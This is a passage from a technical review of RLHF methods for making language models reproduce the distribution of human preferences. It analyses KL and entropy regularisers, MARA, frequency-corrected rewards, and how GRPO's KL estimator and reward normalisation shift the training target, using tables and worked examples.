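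They trained each language model with β set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Because they treat r/β as the reward, the target changes with β. For each β, they compared the KL penalty with conditional matching at the three thresholds.

#### Preference matching divergence

To measure how well a policy matched its target, the team generated two responses to each test prompt and computed each one's share of their combined probability, as they had done for the reference models. They compared these shares with the Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the reward model's rewards divided by β.

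The *preference matching divergence* is the KL divergence from the policy's two probabilities to the reward model's, averaged over the test prompts. It is zero if the policy has the right ratio for every pair.

The next table gives the results for the value of β at which each language model improved most.

| Model and regulariser | Divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy | KL from reference |
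|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, τ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, τ = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, τ = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, τ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 0.04 |
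| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, τ = 0.3 | 0.71 | 256 | 7.33 | 1.64 | 0.06 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, τ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 257 | 7.82 | 1.51 | 0.10 |

The drops from 2.23 to 1.57 and from 1.16 to 0.68 are reductions of about 30% and 41%. At the other values of β, the best threshold reduced the divergence by 13% and 26% for Llama-2-7B, and by 19% and 24% for OPT-1.3B. Conditional matching had a lower divergence than the KL penalty in all 18 comparisons, but the tables give only one number per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

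The remaining divergences are large. If a policy gives nearly all of a pair's probability to one response, its divergence is 0.69 when the reward model predicts that people would split evenly, and 1.57 when it predicts that only 21% would prefer that response. The best OPT result is about 0.69, and the best Llama result at β = 1 is 1.57.

#### A puzzle about β

The results for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1 are hard to reconcile with the definition of the measure. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the rewards by ten, which makes the target much sharper. Let D(c) be the average divergence of a fixed policy on fixed pairs when the rewards are multiplied by c. This function is convex in c, so

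D(10) ≥ 10 D(1) − 9 D(0)

D(0) is at most log 2, or 0.69, because equal rewards imply an even split. With the KL penalty at β = 1, OPT-1.3B scored 1.17. The same policy would therefore score at least 5.5 on the same pairs at β = 0.1.

The policy trained at β = 0.1 scored only 1.16. Training on the sharper rewards should have improved its fit, but its reported KL divergence from the reference model was just 0.02, so it seems to have changed very little. One possible explanation is that the team calculated the divergence with the same reward scale at every β. In that case, the 41% improvement at β = 0.1 would not measure the distance to the stated target. The comparisons at β = 1 don't have this problem, and their best reductions were 30% for Llama-2-7B and 24% for OPT-1.3B.

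### Longer responses

The conditional regulariser roughly doubled response length. The average was 256 or 257 tokens in several settings and never higher, which suggests that nearly every response in those settings reached a length limit.

A threshold on tokens would explain this. Suppose that at some step the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.5, another 0.3, and the rest much less, and that the policy hasn't yet moved away from the reference model. The KL penalty for this step is zero on average. With τ = 0.3, the two likely tokens bring an average bonus of

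0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 ≈ 0.71

With τ = 0.5, only the first token counts and the bonus is 0.35. Each extra step like this raises the score, so the policy is rewarded for longer responses. Going from 108 tokens to 254 would add about 100 to the score at τ = 0.3, far more than typical differences in reward. The incentive is stronger at lower thresholds, where responses are also longer on average.

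The extra length also makes the fall in divergence harder to interpret. As we saw with the reference models, differences in length push a policy's preference between two responses towards 0 or 1. If almost all responses are equally long, one cause of these extreme preferences disappears, so the divergence could fall even if the model expressed people's opinions in the same proportions as before.

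It could also fall if the pairs became more alike. If the team scored each model on its own responses, and the conditional models wrote pairs of long answers with similar rewards, the reward model would predict splits closer to even. A policy with extreme preferences would then be penalised less. To separate these explanations, one could score all the models on the same pairs and use only pairs of equal length. Xiao and colleagues list the effect of length on rewards and preferences as an important question for future work.

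Even with those controls, the divergence would still compare individual texts, so it can't replace the grouping of answers by opinion described earlier.

### Lower entropy and higher perplexity

Surprisingly, the reported entropy fell under a regulariser that rewards entropy. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it was 1.05 with the KL penalty, 0.79 at τ = 0.3 and 0.56 at τ = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on responses above the threshold, which makes its output less diverse.

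If these figures are averages per token, another possible explanation is that the policy raised the entropy of the whole response, as the objective intends, by writing longer responses, even though each token became more predictable. Multiplying by the average length gives a rough entropy for complete responses of 1.05 × 108 ≈ 113 with the KL penalty and 0.79 × 254 ≈ 201 at τ = 0.3. This doesn't hold for OPT-1.3B at β = 1 and τ = 0.1, where the same calculation gives 154, compared with 164 for the KL penalty.

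Perplexity moved in the opposite direction, from 4.82 to 10.73 for Llama-2-7B at τ = 0.1. Both can happen together because perplexity averages a quantity that grows exponentially with a response's average surprise, so a few very unpredictable responses raise it a lot. For example, if 97% of responses were very predictable, with a perplexity of 1.5, and 3% were gibberish, with a perplexity of 310, the average perplexity would be 10.8 and the entropy per token 0.57. The averages alone can't show whether this happened, but they are a reason not to treat τ = 0.1 as a success just because it lowered the divergence.

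Xiao and colleagues describe their results as robust to the choice of threshold. This is fair for the divergence, but the perplexity of the text rose from 6.78 at τ = 0.5 to 20.82 at τ = 0.1 for OPT-1.3B at β = 1. They recommend thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 as a compromise between matching the target and producing readable text. However, if the thresholds apply to tokens, the exact guarantee covers the fewest responses at these settings.

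They read low perplexity as a sign of good text, which is only partly right. Here perplexity measures how predictable a model's output is to the model itself, so a policy that always gave the same answer would have the lowest possible perplexity, 1. A policy that reproduced a wide range of opinions should have a somewhat higher perplexity, so the rise from 4.82 to 5.64 at τ = 0.3 is not necessarily a loss of quality. Human ratings would help settle this, but the reported results don't include any. On mathematics problems, where accuracy is a clearer check, *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that a model did best when training aimed for moderate entropy and worse when it aimed higher.

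## Experiments with adjusted objectives, and the limits of training

Xiao and colleagues measured how far their trained models were from a target distribution. Most other groups that changed the regulariser or the reward wanted more varied or more accurate answers, and measured variety or accuracy instead. Their results are still relevant to matching a target distribution, partly because some of the trained models ended up far from the optimum of their training objective.

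### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

The KL penalty gives its entropy and cross-entropy parts the same weight. Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, separates them:

maximise E[r(x,y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Setting α = β restores the KL penalty. In general, the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) exp(r(x,y)/α)

The method addresses the small values of β that developers use, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and 20% another, and the reference model produces both equally often. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum raises the 4-to-1 ratio to the tenth power, which makes the majority's response about a million times as likely as the other. Increasing α to 1 restores the 4-to-1 ratio.

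Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, but the proportions are exact only if β is zero or the reference model is uniform. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum for the drinks is 58% coffee, 33% tea and 9% water, compared with a target of 60%, 30% and 10%. The error is small because the drinks have fairly similar reference probabilities. If the reference probabilities of two long responses differ by a factor of 10²⁰, raising those probabilities to the power 0.1 still leaves a factor of 100 between them.

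The optimum can also be obtained by taking the KL optimum at the same β, raising each response's probability to the power β/α, and rescaling. This works like sampling whole responses at temperature α/β. It keeps responses in the same order of probability, whereas ordinary temperature is applied to each next-token distribution separately and can change which complete response is most likely.

For training, Slocum and colleagues use a version of the DPO loss:

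−log σ(α log [π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for 5,000 steps, with β = 0.1 and temperatures α/β from 1 to 11. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine pairings. In six, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

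At a temperature of 11, α is 1.1, close to the value for proportional representation. Quality had fallen at this temperature, but the text was still mostly readable. Text sampled from the exact optimum would not be. If the reference model spreads 99% of its probability at each step over seven sensible tokens and 1% over 32,000 others, raising these probabilities to the power 1/11 gives the 32,000 tokens more than 1,000 times the combined weight of the seven. So the trained model must have been far from the optimum. We should expect this from a DPO-style loss, which constrains only the responses that people compared, and from a short run that starts with a model that writes well.

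Slocum and colleagues also tested mathematics, using another version of Mistral-7B. On the hardest problems from a grade-school dataset, their method solved 10% more than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, higher temperatures also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. These experiments measure diversity, problem-solving and calibration, but not whether the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it.

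### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Separate weights reduce the reference model's influence but don't remove it. The problem is clearest when several answers have the same reward, because the KL optimum then keeps them in the reference model's proportions for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

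1. Choose a reward threshold, and call every response that reaches it good.
2. Among the good responses, choose the one that the reference model finds most likely as the anchor, z.
3. Leave the rewards of the other responses alone, and replace the reward of each good response y with

r(x,z) + β [log π_ref(y=z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref(y=z|x) is the reference probability of the anchor. The extra reward for a rare good response exactly offsets its low reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from the responses it has just sampled.

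MARA is a special case of correcting the reward to reach a chosen target, where the target is uniform over the good responses. Suppose coffee and tea count as good and water doesn't. With β = 1 and tea as the anchor, the optimum is 49% coffee, 49% tea and 2% water. A uniform target suits a mathematics problem with several correct solutions, but it doesn't reflect that twice as many people want coffee as tea.

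GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model producing a single answer. MARA kept both answers, and in many runs their frequencies were close to equal. The intended distribution is known here, so the experiment does test whether training matches a target, though only with two possible outputs.

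Most of the failed runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training, but not all did. The KL optimum favours 1 at every β, so the optimum alone can't explain why a run would collapse to 2.

In the next experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions from real chats and compared MARA with two standard algorithms. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the others, while RLOO compares each response with the average of the rest.

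| Method | Reward on test questions | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the last row is clearly different from GRPO and RLOO. Semantic diversity, which compares the meanings of the responses, fell with every method. The experiment measured quality and diversity but had no target proportions.

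*SAGE* changes the reference model instead of the reward. It reshapes the reference to favour less common solution paths where the model's uncertainty suggests that several are plausible. Both approaches give rare solutions more weight without using the proportions of people's preferences.

### Other divergences in trained models

Replacing the usual KL penalty with another divergence might preserve more of a model's variety, even though it doesn't produce the softmax target. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Choice of Divergence*, using tasks with checkable answers. They compared the usual penalty with KL(π_ref ‖ π); the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two; and a family of divergences between the two KL directions.

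Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries for the Bird benchmark, then tested on Bird, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics problems unlike anything in the training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. With 16 attempts, a problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts.

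| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

On the training benchmark, the direction of the KL penalty made almost no difference. On other benchmarks, the usual penalty did much worse than the alternatives, and on mathematics it did worse than training with no penalty.

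Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the "mass-covering" nature of the alternatives, but their method changes more than the divergence. It separates out the prompts that the model already solves at least six times out of eight. On these prompts, it uses no reward and only keeps the policy close to correct answers that the original model produced, which for KL(π_ref ‖ π) amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those answers. On the harder prompts, it uses the reward and no penalty. The weight on the divergence also differs, at 0.01 for the usual KL penalty and 0.2 for the best Jensen–Shannon run.

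A further experiment suggests that rehearsing old answers has a large effect. When both parts of the training included every prompt, the 16-attempt scores rose to 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider, but the single-attempt score on Bird fell to 57.4. With more rehearsal, the model kept more of its original range but learned less. The study measured accuracy over one or many attempts, so a model could score well with any mixture of correct answers.

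### Choosing the target first

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start by writing down the distribution they want. For a task with a checker, it is the reference model with all incorrect answers removed:

p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) v(x,y)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities. If v is the reward, this distribution is also the limit of the KL optimum as β approaches zero, so the target itself isn't new. What changes is the divergence that training minimises to reach it.

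Ordinary training on the KL-regularised objective minimises the divergence from the policy to the KL optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with a parameter a, which runs from KL(p ‖ π) at a = 0 to KL(π ‖ p) as a approaches 1. Each sampled answer gets the score

[(p(y|x)/π(y|x))^(1−a) − 1] / (1 − a)

When a is small, a correct answer that the policy produces too rarely gets a high score. When a is close to 1, all correct answers get nearly the same score, as in ordinary reward-based training.

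The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof, and tested it on 200 problems. With a = 0.999, the model performed much like the standard algorithms. With a = 0.25, it solved the most problems of any model when given 256 attempts, but its first attempt succeeded less often. The GRPO-trained model did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original model overtook it at 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

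A fully flexible policy would reach the same target under any of these divergences. So the choice of divergence can matter only because a real network can't represent the target exactly, or because training stops before reaching it. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell which is responsible. They mainly compare success rates and the variety of the proofs, not the distance to their stated target.

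The main GRPO run had no KL penalty and gave every correct proof a reward of 1. Every mixture of correct proofs therefore scores equally well under the objective. To explain why a policy would write the same proof 16 times, we have to look at how the policy changes during training.

### How training on expected reward concentrates probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu analyse this in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z_i, called a logit, and a probability p_i proportional to exp(z_i). Let a_i be the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward exactly, each logit changes at the rate

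dz_i/dt = p_i a_i

The factor p_i appears because the policy produces outcome i in that fraction of its samples. Subtracting the rates for two outcomes gives

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

So if two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the probability of the more common one grows proportionally faster. For example, if a model starts out giving one correct solution 20% of the time, another 10% of the time and wrong answers (treated as one outcome for simplicity) 70% of the time, solving these equations shows that the ratio between the correct solutions grows from 2 to 1 to 14 to 1 when 99% of answers are correct, and to 43 to 1 at 99.9%. The model loses the second solution although both count equally in the objective.

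Sinha and colleagues go further, claiming that collapse is inevitable regardless of regularisation or training algorithm, and that it happens even when all rewards are equal. Their theorem doesn't support these claims.

If all the outcomes have equal rewards, every a_i is zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the common solution gains probability only while there are still wrong answers to lower the average reward.

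The proof also contains no entropy or KL term. Adding an entropy bonus with weight one replaces r_i with r_i − log p_i in the equations, including in the average. At the softmax target, r_i − log p_i is the same for every outcome, so no probability changes and the policy stays there.

The drift comes from combining this objective with ordinary gradient steps on logits. Mirror ascent, the idealised method from the discussion of early stopping, changes log p_i at a rate of a_i, without the factor p_i, so it would keep the two correct solutions at 2 to 1 throughout. A neural network follows neither method's path exactly, because its parameters affect many outputs at once.

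This matters in practice because many developers now train with little or no regularisation. According to the RLHF Book, they mostly use a small, fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL term. Some earlier projects instead adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen level. The target then depends on the β that this KL budget produces. In the drinks example, a budget of 0.087 gives β = 1.

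### Dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency

To cancel the factor p_i, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability and treat the result as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k

This is zero when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, as long as no reward is negative.

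An earlier section described the same operation as a mistake developers could make with the term C₂/π. Here the reward replaces C₂, and the effect is deliberate. Training then maximises Σ r_k log p_k, which minimises the KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy.

For rewards from a Bradley–Terry model, the target should be proportional to exp(r), not r. The drinks' rewards are negative, so the method can't use them directly. If we shift them so that water's reward is zero, the method gives 62% coffee, 38% tea and no water. Using exp(r) as the reward fixes this.

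The method is attractive for matching opinions because it counts outcomes rather than texts. If a program can recognise which drink a sentence suggests, all nine tea sentences count towards tea's frequency, and extra paraphrases no longer inflate tea's share. But someone has to define the outcomes first. If every complete text counts as its own outcome, each one usually appears only once in a group of samples, so the correction multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

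Sinha and colleagues tested the method, combined with GRPO, on a grid with several equally rewarded regions, and this time they measured the distance to a known target. In two dimensions, it reduced the distance by 89% compared with ordinary GRPO, from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, where there are many more outcomes, it reduced the distance by 29%.

Another experiment used a small grid in which 35 paths led to one outcome and seven to another with the same reward. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus chose the first outcome almost every time. The paraphrase problem explains part of this imbalance, because a policy that perfectly optimised an entropy bonus over paths would still choose that outcome 35 times out of 42, or 83% of the time. The rest must have come from something else, such as the training dynamics or a weak bonus. The corrected method produced both outcomes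 at similar rates.

The language-model experiments used Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on puzzles with a known list of valid answers, and measured the percentage of those answers that the model found.

| Task | GRPO | With the frequency correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in coverage, but a model can cover the answers without producing them in any particular proportions. The settings also make an exact match unlikely. To keep rare outcomes from getting huge rewards, the algorithm never divides a reward by less than a minimum frequency. The best result on causal graphs used groups of 16 samples and a minimum of 0.2, so the rewards for outcomes that appeared one, two or three times in a group were all multiplied by five. Only outcomes that appeared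 at least four times got a smaller multiplier.

Small groups add another error, because the algorithm can't reward an outcome that is missing from the sample. With groups of 16 and no minimum, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, I calculate that training would settle at about 62% coffee, 31% tea and 7% water. Water's share is too low because about a third of the groups don't contain it.

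Sinha et al. and GX-Chen et al. also applied their methods to the same drug-design task. With the stricter reward threshold, the frequency correction raised the number of good molecules found from 418 to 1,580, and MARA raised it from 1,614 to 1,796. The baseline algorithm had the same name in both studies but found almost four times as many molecules in the MARA study, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

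### Matching within a group of samples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, avoid defining outcomes by comparing only the responses in each group. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization, gives each sampled response a target share proportional to exp(r/α). It computes the policy's share from the average log probability per token:

φ(y) = (1/|y|) log π(y|x)

The policy's share is proportional to exp(φ(y)). The method adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

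The paper states that if this extra term dominates and reaches zero, the policy produces responses in proportion to exp(r/α). With α = 1, this would be preference matching, but dividing by length prevents it, as in SimPO. If people split 60–40 between two 100-token responses, matching that split with the division in place makes the policy about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely to produce the first as the second. Without the division, the loss would have the right target for the sampled responses, but small per-token differences would again make the policy's shares extreme.

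The method may still be useful for exploration. On a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%. These results measure quality and don't test the claim about proportions.

### The KL penalty that GRPO actually applies

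GRPO is a common basis for these experiments, and two of its details change the objective. The first is how it estimates the KL penalty. For a sampled response, let ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). The original version of GRPO adds β times

ρ − log ρ − 1

to the loss. Averaged over the policy's samples, this equals KL(π ‖ π_ref), because ρ averages to 1. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and it holds the samples fixed while computing it. The gradient for one sample is

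−ρ ∇log π(y|x) + ∇log π(y|x)

The second part averages to zero. The first averages to −Σ π_ref(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). The estimate has the right value, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. GX-Chen and colleagues mention this possibility, citing a 2025 analysis by Tang and Munos.

In the drinks example, that divergence gives a less extreme optimum when β is small, but the optimum still doesn't match the target distribution. In longer text, GRPO applies the estimate to each token, so it penalises the next-token distributions at the points the policy reaches. It doesn't penalise an early token for leading to text where the policy later departs from the reference model.

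Other ways of writing the penalty have different effects. Adding log(π/π_ref) to the loss for each sample imposes no penalty, because the term's gradient averages to zero. An entropy bonus implemented by adding log π to the loss has no effect for the same reason. Treating log(π/π_ref) as a constant and subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

### Why group-normalised rewards prevent a match

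GRPO also rescales the rewards. For each prompt, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing removes the scale of the rewards, which in a reward model reflects how much people disagree.

Groups of two show the effect most simply. If the two responses have different rewards, their normalised scores are +1 and −1, however large or small the difference was. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and we add an entropy bonus with a weight of one and an exact gradient. Averaging over all the groups, training then maximises p + H(π), where p is the probability of the preferred response. The optimum is always 73%. With larger groups, the normalised scores push harder:

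| How people split | Preference-matching policy | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 73% | 97% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 73% | 97% |
| 99–1 | 99% | 73% | 97% |

No single entropy weight can fix this, because the policy gives the same answer for a near-even split as for near-unanimity. The scale factor differs between prompts and changes as the policy changes, so a developer can't compensate by adjusting the weight, as they could if the factor were fixed.

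The same scaling also weakens a separate KL penalty. When answers are checkable and groups are large, it multiplies the gradient of the success rate by 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the current success rate. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, where a penalty with weight β has about a tenth of its intended strength relative to the reward.

Subtracting the average is less harmful. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that GRPO's average is biased because it includes the response being scored. This multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G for groups of G responses. With 16 responses, this has the same effect as increasing β by about 7%. Their own GRPO runs leave out the division by the standard deviation.

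A developer who wants to keep the division can add the entropy bonus to the reward before normalising. Each response's score is then r(x,y) − log π(y|x), which is the same for every response at the softmax target. The normalised scores there are all zero, so training leaves the policy unchanged. The division can still distort the path training takes, and it magnifies small errors in the reward near the target.
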